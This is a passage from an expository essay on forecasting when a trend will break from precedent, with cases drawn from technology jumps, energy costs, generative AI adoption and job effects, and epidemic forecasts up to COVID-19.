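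Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump. That figure is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, some of them sent in for a bounty, and chose trends that looked likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, examines 50 technologies that its author considers roughly random and finds a big jump in between 4 and 12 of them, using a looser standard for "big" than AI Impacts did.

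Trends in the AI Impacts data averaged about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which implies a 2 percent chance of one over 20 years (1 − 0.999^20). The modern rate may be higher, because the average includes long stretches of ancient history with few data points and most of the jumps came after 1800. But the sample was chosen for its jumps, which biases the estimate upward.

Some of the jumps were predictable. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners, but they could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Their speed grew along with their range, and when two pilots made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles brought a similar jump in 1957, because a missile that coasts most of the way must travel extremely fast to get that far. Grace points out that anyone watching the separate trend in rocket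 speeds could have forecast the jump in the speed of delivering weapons. A good way to argue that "this time is different" is to show that a second trend, already measured, is about to overtake the first.

Other famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. After the printing press, the number of books in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104, which was a change in growth rate rather than a jump. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, one of the changes coincided with a jump. If that quick count holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress afterward.

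How far ahead of trend a technology appears depends heavily on the baseline. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve then failed completely, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

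### How technology forecasts turned out

Trends show how often breaks happen but not whether anyone predicts them. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the year 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and counted an average of 2 or better as accurate. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard. The highest-rated were cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

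Military forecasters seem to have done far better. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. By contrast, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found a success rate of only 14 percent for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

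Most of this gap could come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30 percent of the forecast's length. Kott and Perconti required only that a tested system exist somewhere in the world by 2020. If a 1996 forecast predicted a robotic scout vehicle for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2005 falls outside their window of 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats. Neither figure is a general measure of how accurate technology forecasts are. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) recommends the 76 percent figure to NATO's planners, but they can learn little about timing from it.

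The studies agree more about which technologies are predictable. About 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The military forecasts averaged 0.87 for sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to extend. People experienced the results as a revolution, although extrapolating the trend had predicted much of it.

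Forecasters were also much too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a milder reading but concludes that they did expect about that share to come true. Giving each innovation a 90 percent chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50 percent chance. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were right. The blogger Dan Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited in support of that claim and found that 7 percent were right. Another review, *Assessing Kurzweil*, is more favorable because many of the predictions were specific enough that getting even 30 percent right would far exceed chance, but it too finds his self-assessment very poor.

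Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid selecting for failures, and every one of them had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Luu then added people he remembered as accurate, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50 percent) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100 percent). Because he chose them from memory, their scores are little evidence of how common accurate forecasters are, but their methods can still be compared with the futurists'. Yegge knew his industry in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Caplan bet against other people's bold claims and mostly made conservative ones himself. Such predictions are likely to be right but give little warning of a break.

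Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from government and industry documents and was able to check 435. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and events happened earlier than forecast about as often as later. In their own sample, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, does not find that comparison convincing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concludes that little can be learned from old forecasts, because most of them state no probability, many are too vague to check ("sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000), and nobody recorded what a simple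 baseline would have predicted at the time.

None of these scores counts the technologies that forecasters missed, which belong in the tornado table's row for breaks that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts that technology forecasts are usually too optimistic, but cites mobile phones and computers as technologies that even some of their inventors underestimated.

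### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The standard formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic:

share of users at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is when the product reaches half its ceiling. Suppose two products each start with 1 percent of the population and have *r* = 0.5 per year, but the first has a ceiling of 20 percent and the second a ceiling of 100 percent.

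| Year | Share if the ceiling is 20% | Share if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 60.0% |

After two years, no ordinary survey could tell the two products apart. Raising the first product's growth rate to 0.55 brings its early figures to 2.7 and 6.4 percent, so even four years of data would hardly help. This is because the formula is almost exactly *K*e^(−*rt*₀) × e^(*rt*) when the share is small. Early data therefore determine the growth rate and the value of *K*e^(−*rt*₀), but a low ceiling with an early midpoint can give the same value as a high ceiling with a late one. Estimating the ceiling requires information from outside the curve, such as how many people have a use for the product and could afford it.

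According to Luu, the futurist Alvin Toffler tended to declare a trend important and likely to continue just as it was about to stop. Kurzweil knows about S-curves but assumes that a new technology will always take over when the old one flattens. In 2001 he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

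### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

Energy forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power, repeatedly predicting that its growth would soon level off. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. Through most of the 2010s the agency's main scenarios showed new installations staying near their current level, but installations rose every year. The agency replies that its scenarios show the effects of existing policies and are not forecasts, but governments and companies used them as forecasts. This is a clear case of false precedent, in which the agency assumed that yearly installations would stay flat when it could have extrapolated their upward trend.

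In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and every projection was below 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. They got better forecasts from the simple rule that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They based the range of outcomes around each forecast on the rule's past errors for other technologies.

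Nuclear power is an example of a "this time is different" claim that proved wrong. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". (Some historians think he had fusion in mind.) In the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country had only 104 that year. Construction became more expensive as builders gained experience, and the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original estimate.

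Strauss had an impressive argument for cheap nuclear power, since a kilogram of uranium holds vastly more energy than a kilogram of coal. But fuel is a small part of the cost of a nuclear plant, and in 1954 there was no American commercial plant from which to measure the other costs. By 2009, solar panels had more than thirty years of recorded prices, which had fallen from around $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to a few dollars. Factories also make panels by the million, so they can correct mistakes quickly, while a reactor takes years to build on its own site. A measured cost trend is no guarantee, as the *Great Eastern*'s curve shows, but a forecaster in 2009 had much more reason to expect cheap solar power than one in 1954 had to expect cheap nuclear power. Green hydrogen and carbon capture also lacked a comparable cost record, and recent forecasts for both have run well ahead of construction.

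### Generative AI spreads faster than the PC did

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a large sample of Americans whether they used programs such as ChatGPT, with questions modelled on old government surveys about computers. When they repeated the survey in August 2025, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 55 percent of adults under 65 had used generative AI. About 20 percent used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

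A forecaster who had used the PC as a precedent would have greatly underestimated AI adoption. The comparison does favor AI, though, because a PC in 1984 cost well over a thousand dollars, while a person in 2023 could try a chatbot for free on a phone they already owned. The slow part of adoption, getting smartphones and internet access to people, had already happened.

How much people use a technology is also a weak measure of its economic effect. In the same 2025 survey, workers spent about 6 percent of their hours using generative AI and reported savings equal to 1.6 percent of all working time. Bick and colleagues estimate from this that the technology might have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since late 2022. But the estimate relies on self-reported savings, and an employee who finishes early does not necessarily produce more.

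In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled from about 1995, 14 years after the PC was introduced, and slowed again a decade later. Someone who said in 1987 that computers would transform the economy was right about the direction but could easily have been wrong about the date by ten years.

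### Will machines end work?

People have predicted mass unemployment from machines for at least two centuries. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth: Is This Time Different?* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews these fears. English textile workers began smashing machines in 1811. The economist David Ricardo, at first an optimist, decided in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers as a class. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" and predicted a 15-hour week within a century. He was about right that incomes would multiply, but the normal working week is still more than twice as long as he expected. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income. Unemployment was then about 5 percent, and it fell below 4 percent within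 two years.

These predictions were all wrong about total employment, but some were right about particular workers. Britain had roughly a quarter of a million handloom weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s. Wages in general rose little during the first decades of industrialization. Mokyr and colleagues stress that the long-run gains came too late for many of the workers machines replaced.

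This record offers only limited reassurance. There have been perhaps five big waves of alarm, and if each had carried a 30 percent chance of coming true, there would still have been a 17 percent chance that all five failed (0.7^5). The five cases are also not independent, since they may all have failed for the same reason: people could still do many things that machines could not.

The economist David Autor explains that reason in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Most jobs combine several tasks. When a machine takes over one of them, the others become more valuable, and if the product gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it. American banks installed about 300,000 additional cash machines between 1995 and 2010. Each branch then needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more time selling services. The country had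 slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, though that number has since fallen by roughly a third as customers moved to banking by phone. Even when an occupation collapses, higher incomes create demand elsewhere. Farming fell from 41 percent of American employment in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000 without lasting mass unemployment.

The most quoted recent alarm comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), *The Future of Employment*. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, trained a statistical model on those labels, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Over the following ten years, American payroll jobs rose by about 20 million. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically do, not how many would disappear, so this growth does not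 refute them. Newspapers presented their estimate as a prediction of job losses. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, looked at the tasks that individual workers perform, which vary a lot within an occupation, and estimated 9 percent.

Economists cite the horse as a case in which the reassuring pattern broke. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, as the railways expanded, because trains brought more goods that people had to haul to and from the station. Their number peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. A forecaster in 1900 who expected horses to survive the next machine because they had survived sixty years of steam would have been wrong. Railways had replaced horses only on long journeys, while cars, lorries and tractors did nearly everything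 a horse could do, for less than the cost of its feed.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote, learn new trades, and sometimes want to buy a service from another person, and these differences matter to the forecast. The example still shows that Autor's argument depends on machines leaving people with valuable tasks, as past machines did. An AI system that could do all of those tasks at lower cost would remove that protection, however many earlier alarms had been false.

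The first few years of data show little sign that generative AI has disrupted the labor market. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 2 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier computing technologies spread.

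Averages can hide losses among people who are just starting out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the largest American payroll company and found that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and higher interest rates could also explain the decline. It remained when the researchers compared workers within the same company, which makes those explanations less likely, though it does not exclude them. In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic, the AI company, reported no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but weak evidence that firms were hiring fewer young ones.

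If the fall in hiring lasts, young programmers may end up like the handloom weavers, who lost their trade while total employment grew. The claim that machines will end work would be true only if total employment fell and stayed down, and none of these studies found that.

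## Epidemics

Health officials must decide early whether a new outbreak will fade, as usual, or spread much further, because one that doubles every week is about a thousand times larger after ten weeks. Economists, by contrast, can wait years for employment figures before deciding whether a technology has broken the old pattern. Since 1976, health officials have both overestimated and underestimated outbreaks.

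| Outbreak | What people claimed | Precedent they used | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A deadly pandemic within a year | The 1918 influenza | No pandemic | False novelty |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005 | 5 to 150 million deaths in the next influenza pandemic | The 1918 influenza | H5N1 caused no pandemic | Condition not met |
| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | A pandemic, with up to 65,000 British deaths | Earlier pandemics | A pandemic, with 457 British deaths | Right about spread, wrong about severity |
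| Ebola, April 2014 | The outbreak is still small | Outbreaks of about 400 cases at most | More than 28,000 cases | False precedent |
| Ebola, September 2014 | 550,000 reported cases by January if nothing changes | Growth in August | About 19,000 | Condition not met |
| COVID-19, February 2020 | Similar to severe influenza | Influenza | About 15 million excess deaths in two years | False precedent |
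| Mpox, 2022 | Outbreaks stay small and local | Outbreaks in Africa | 87,000 cases and 140 deaths in a year | False precedent on spread |
| H5N1, 2024 onward | A pandemic is only a matter of time | High death rates in earlier cases | No spread between people found in the United States | Open |

### Three influenza alarms

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus that resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 of them (Sencer and Millar 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). David Sencer, who ran the US government's public health agency, now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, recalls that the 1918 pandemic weighed heavily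 on the decision. The government vaccinated 45 million people, according to Sencer's *Swine-Origin Influenza*, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

The experts had not predicted a pandemic, so this is not a plain case of false novelty. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's official study (1978), found that most of the experts had privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but they gave politicians no such estimate. The health secretary then told the White House budget office that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The experts' private forecasts were reasonable, and the serious error came in communicating them. When no pandemic occurs, a forecast of 20 percent gets a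 Brier score of 0.04 (lower is better), while a forecast of near certainty gets almost 1.

Another argument in 1976 was that a pandemic was due. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had said that pandemics came every 11 years. Sencer and Millar point out that newspapers were again suggesting in 2005 that one was overdue. But the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 were 39, 11 and 41 years apart, so they don't follow a regular cycle. If the chance of a pandemic is the same every year, a long time without one doesn't make the next more likely.

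In 2005, the alarm was about H5N1, a bird flu virus that was killing about half of the people known to have caught it. David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response, said that the next influenza pandemic could kill between 5 and 150 million people. The World Health Organization (WHO) quickly offered a lower estimate of 2 to 7.4 million. Both figures applied only if a pandemic occurred, and neither came with a date, so they can't be scored. Many people still took them as predictions about H5N1, which has so far infected few humans. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) reports 1,005 cases in 25 countries between 2003 and October 2026.

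A new H1N1 virus caused a pandemic in 2009. That July the British government published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths in Britain, and the official count was 457. American advisers considered 30,000 to 90,000 deaths plausible in the United States, where the CDC later estimated about 12,500. People who had warned of worldwide spread were right, but their severity figures were too high, partly because many older people already had some immunity from related viruses.

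### Ebola outgrows its record

Before 2014, Ebola outbreaks had killed many of the people they infected but had stayed small. The highest death toll was 280, in 1976, according to Medical Xpress (2014). In spring 2014, when an outbreak in Guinea had killed at least 78 people, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called it "unprecedented". MSF was referring to how far the disease had travelled, according to WFAE (2014).

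WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, answered with the base rate. *WHO downplays Ebola outbreak* quotes him as saying "This is relatively small still" and adding that the biggest outbreaks had passed 400 cases. MSF's director general replied that this outbreak had reached several places at once, including a large city. Hartl had a fair answer to that too, because Ebola had reached Libreville, the capital of Gabon, in the 1990s without causing a disaster.

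Hartl's facts were correct, but they described earlier outbreaks, mostly in remote areas. By June an MSF official had called the epidemic "totally out of control". *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports that it eventually caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths. *Pandemic* (Nuzzo, 2016) notes that experts had also expected only limited outbreaks of Zika, a mosquito-borne virus, until it spread across the Americas.

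In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues projected the spread of Ebola for CDC in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. Cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone had been doubling about every 20 days. They extended that growth to project 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015, then multiplied these figures by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave the 1.4 million that appeared in headlines. The two countries had reported about 19,000 cases by 20 January.

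A small error in the growth rate has a large effect over such a period. If cases double every 18 days, 8,000 cases grow to about 510,000 in 108 days, but if they double every 25 days, they reach only about 160,000.

### Scoring a warning that people act on

CDC's projection was a *conditional forecast*, meaning that it applied only if neither the medical response nor people's behaviour changed. Meltzer and colleagues also published a scenario in which 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home by late December. In that case they expected the epidemic to be almost over by 20 January. They wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" if governments carried out their plans.

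Many people also regard the projection as a *self-defeating forecast*, meaning that its publication helped prevent what it predicted. CDC's history, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits it with speeding up and enlarging the international response. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that donors had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. It also cites an assessment that cases fell much as the model had predicted once the response took effect. When CDC cut its estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributed the change to more hospital care, home isolation and safer burials.

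The timing suggests that the warning doesn't fully explain why there were fewer cases than projected. By 28 September, days after CDC published its report, the two countries had reported about 6,000 cases, while the projection for 30 September was 8,000. Liberia's reporting was falling behind, so the true gap may have been smaller. In Lofa County, one of the worst-hit parts of Liberia, new cases had already peaked in August. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a simulation that included the county's extra hospital beds but assumed that people behaved as before. Half of its runs produced at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, far more than the county reported. People in Lofa had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead before CDC's report appeared, because they saw neighbours dying.

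Other modellers made the same mistake. Chretien and colleagues checked 22 forecasts that assumed no new measures and found 18 were too high. Methods that included a gradual slowdown in growth had about 90 percent less error. A forecaster could have expected some slowing without knowing what foreign governments would do.

A conditional forecast should be scored only if its condition holds, just as a bookmaker refunds bets on a cancelled match. The forecaster should also say how likely the condition is. Suppose someone in September 2014 had given a 60 percent chance of more than 500,000 Ebola cases if nothing changed, a 1 percent chance if something did, and a 5 percent chance that nothing would change. The overall probability is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4 percent. Cases stayed below 500,000, so the Brier score is 0.002. Someone who gave 60 percent as an unconditional forecast would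 get a worse score of 0.36.

If that were the only rule, anyone whose disaster failed to arrive could say that the warning had prevented it. Three checks make this defence harder to abuse:

- Did the forecast do well before anyone acted on it? CDC's estimates for early September were within 9 percent of reported cases.
- Did the alternative scenario come true where people took the recommended action? Cases did fall as more patients were isolated.
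- Did the action come before the improvement? In Lofa it was local people who acted, and they did so before the warning.

CDC's forecast therefore did well over a few weeks and supported a sound decision, but its January figure was too high even as an estimate of what would happen without foreign help. Meltzer and colleagues had themselves suggested limiting such projections to about three months.

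### What people knew about COVID-19 in February 2020

By the end of February 2020, China had reported about 79,000 cases of the new coronavirus and more than 2,800 deaths. Chinese researchers had found that 2.3 percent of about 45,000 confirmed patients had died. Early estimates suggested that each patient infected two or more others, and doctors had described infections caught from people without symptoms. Italy, Iran and South Korea had growing outbreaks.

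The obvious precedent for COVID-19 was SARS, caused by a related virus that infected about 8,100 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it. Isolating the sick worked because SARS patients are most infectious when they are visibly ill. Reports of COVID-19 infection without symptoms were a specific reason to doubt that isolation would work again.

Others compared Covid-19 to influenza. On 26 February 2020, President Trump told reporters that the disease was like a flu. Two days later, the senior US health officials Anthony Fauci, Clifford Lane and Robert Redfield made the comparison more carefully in the New England Journal of Medicine. They reasoned that the true death rate might be well below 1 percent because many mild cases went uncounted. The consequences might then be more like those of a severe influenza season or the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 than those of SARS.

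They were about right on the death rate, which later estimates put at around half a percent worldwide. The comparison with seasonal influenza was wrong about the number of infections, because most people have some immunity to seasonal influenza but not to a new virus. If seasonal influenza infects 10 percent of 330 million Americans and kills 0.1 percent of those infected, 33,000 die. If a new virus infects 60 percent and kills 0.5 percent of those infected, 990,000 die. The actual American toll passed one million, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*.

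Some people warned of a break at the time. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told The Atlantic on 24 February 2020 that 40 to 70 percent of people might catch the virus within a year. His estimate was too high for the first year, when most countries imposed restrictions, but about right by the end of the second. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) extrapolated the trend in confirmed cases in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*. They expected further growth with wide uncertainty, and warned that the risks of underestimating and overestimating it were far from equal.

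### Experts and laypeople in the first months

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of 41 American infectious disease modellers, conducted between February and May 2020. In the first four surveys, the group's median forecast of the case count at the end of the week was on average 51 percent too low. From the fifth survey on, the average error was 2.5 percent, so the experts adjusted within about a month.

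The experts also underestimated deaths for the whole year. Their combined forecasts ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the outcome was 336,802, but the range around each forecast contained it. On 16 March, when the country had fewer than a hundred recorded deaths, the group gave a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000, a risk that the central estimate alone would not have shown.

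British experts were less aware of what they didn't know. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey in which 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public made four estimates about the end of the year. They also gave a range for each estimate, which they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer.

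| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

On average, well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the public's 0.5. The public greatly overestimated how deadly the disease would be and greatly underestimated how many people it would infect, so the two errors partly cancelled out in their estimates of the death toll. Even the quarter of the public with the best numerical skills did worse than the experts.

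The experts were volunteers recruited through social media, and most were statisticians or modellers. Only 19 were epidemiologists, so the study provides little evidence about government advisers. It also doesn't show that the experts based their forecasts on influenza or SARS. By April people knew that COVID-19 was serious, and a forecast for December depended largely on how long governments and the public would keep up restrictions.

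### One epidemic can outweigh all the others

Estimating a base rate for severe epidemics requires a much longer record than the past fifty years. In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul, Pan and Parolari used four centuries of outbreaks to estimate that the chance of an epidemic as severe as COVID-19 is about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 18 percent over a decade and 64 percent over fifty years (1 − 0.98^50). A forecaster in 2019 would have been right to consider such an epidemic unlikely in the following year, but should still have accounted for it in a long-term plan.

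Severity varies far more than these percentages suggest. SARS killed 774 people, H5N1 about 455 by 2019, MERS about 860, Ebola in West Africa about 11,300 and the 2009 influenza perhaps 284,000. The average of these five tolls is about 59,000. Adding WHO's estimate of 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 raises the average to 2.5 million, but the median only from about 860 to about 6,100. A forecaster who used the average in 2019 as the expected toll of a new outbreak would have relied on a number that one event soon increased more than 40-fold.

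Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found that deaths in 72 historical epidemics are heavy-tailed in an extreme way. For very large epidemics, they model the chance that deaths exceed *x* roughly as:

P(deaths > *x*) = *C* / *x*^α

Here *C* is a constant, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 0.5, an epidemic a hundred times as deadly is only ten times as rare, so rare disasters add more to the expected toll than common small outbreaks do. The formula's average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and they estimated that α was below 1. Since deaths can't exceed the world's population, they then adjusted the method to get a large but finite risk.

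Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found the evidence for the formula inconclusive. The deaths are compatible with it, but distributions with thinner tails fit equally well. The choice of distribution affects the estimated chance of an epidemic deadlier than any on record, but it matters less for the example above, in which one event far outweighed five others regardless of the formula.

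### Do failed forecasts discredit precaution?

The statistician and physician John Ioannidis and two colleagues argued in 2020 that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes their list of causes, which includes poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. In New York, for example, officials expected to need as many as 140,000 hospital beds for COVID-19 patients, but the peak was under 19,000.

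Ioannidis's best argument is about the harm done by acting on such numbers. Hospitals postponed other treatment, schools closed and people lost their incomes. Those harms were certain, but the benefits depended on forecasts that had proved unreliable. A government that acts on every worst-case forecast can do more damage than the disease, and it won't know it has done so unless someone checks the forecasts.

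Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme risks, and two co-authors replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that "both forecasters and their critics are wrong". A single number describes a heavy-tailed quantity poorly, so a failed single-number forecast reveals little about the danger. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains that an epidemic's growth rate can vary within ordinary limits while the resulting deaths vary enormously, as with the two doubling times for Ebola. Early precaution is valuable because nobody can say how large the outbreak will become. Delay can also make an outbreak much worse. In CDC's Ebola model, starting the response a month later tripled peak daily cases, from 1,335 to 4,178.

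In the same book, Taleb writes that one should ignore the general statistics of pandemics only with "some real reason" to think that "this one is different". This puts the burden of proof on whoever offers reassurance. In early 2020, most people took "this time is different" to mean that COVID-19 would be worse than recent outbreaks. But if the comparison is with the whole history of epidemics, including its rare disasters, the unusual claim is that a fast-spreading new virus can be safely ignored.

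Taleb is right that the failed forecasts don't show the danger was small. Some forecasts were too high, but the British experts' median forecast for deaths was less than half the actual number. Ioannidis had made a low estimate himself. In March 2020 he calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 percent of the population caught the virus, and US deaths passed that number within three weeks.

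To decide how much to spend on a precaution and when to stop, a government can compare its cost with the probability of a pandemic times the harm the precaution would avert. The argument from heavy tails, which also applied to Fort Dix in 1976, is not enough to decide either. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for swine flu vaccine. At a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, that was worth spending if the vaccine would have averted at least $6.75 billion of harm (135 million / 0.02), before counting its side effects. Some officials had also suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have kept much of the protection and avoided the paralysis cases. Closing schools for months costs far more, so it needs stronger evidence or a higher probability. Ioannidis's demand for accurate forecasts matters most for such expensive measures.

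### Forecasting the next few weeks

From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub at the University of Massachusetts Amherst collected weekly predictions from more than 100 models and combined them. Researchers compared the results with a baseline that predicted no change.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the case models did worse than a forecast of no change, and a third did worse than a straight-line trend. It also finds no advantage in combining models. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, which covers about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, finds that combined forecasts outperformed other approaches. Different measures of accuracy may partly explain the disagreement, since the first study used average percentage errors and the second used a score that also rewards well-chosen ranges.

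Cramer and colleagues reported in a 2022 evaluation that the Hub's combined forecast of deaths did clearly better than the baseline. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters had a useful early signal in case counts, but they had no comparable signal for cases themselves.

Case forecasts generally did worst when case numbers were rising or falling quickly. While cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, ranges meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time. A no-change forecast looks good on average because most weeks resemble the week before, but a hospital most needs a forecast when case numbers are changing. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) identify governments' repeated rule changes as another source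 of error.

According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, two studies in Europe found that groups of people tended to predict COVID-19 cases better than models did, but predicted deaths worse than the combined models.

### Mpox and bird flu up to December 2026

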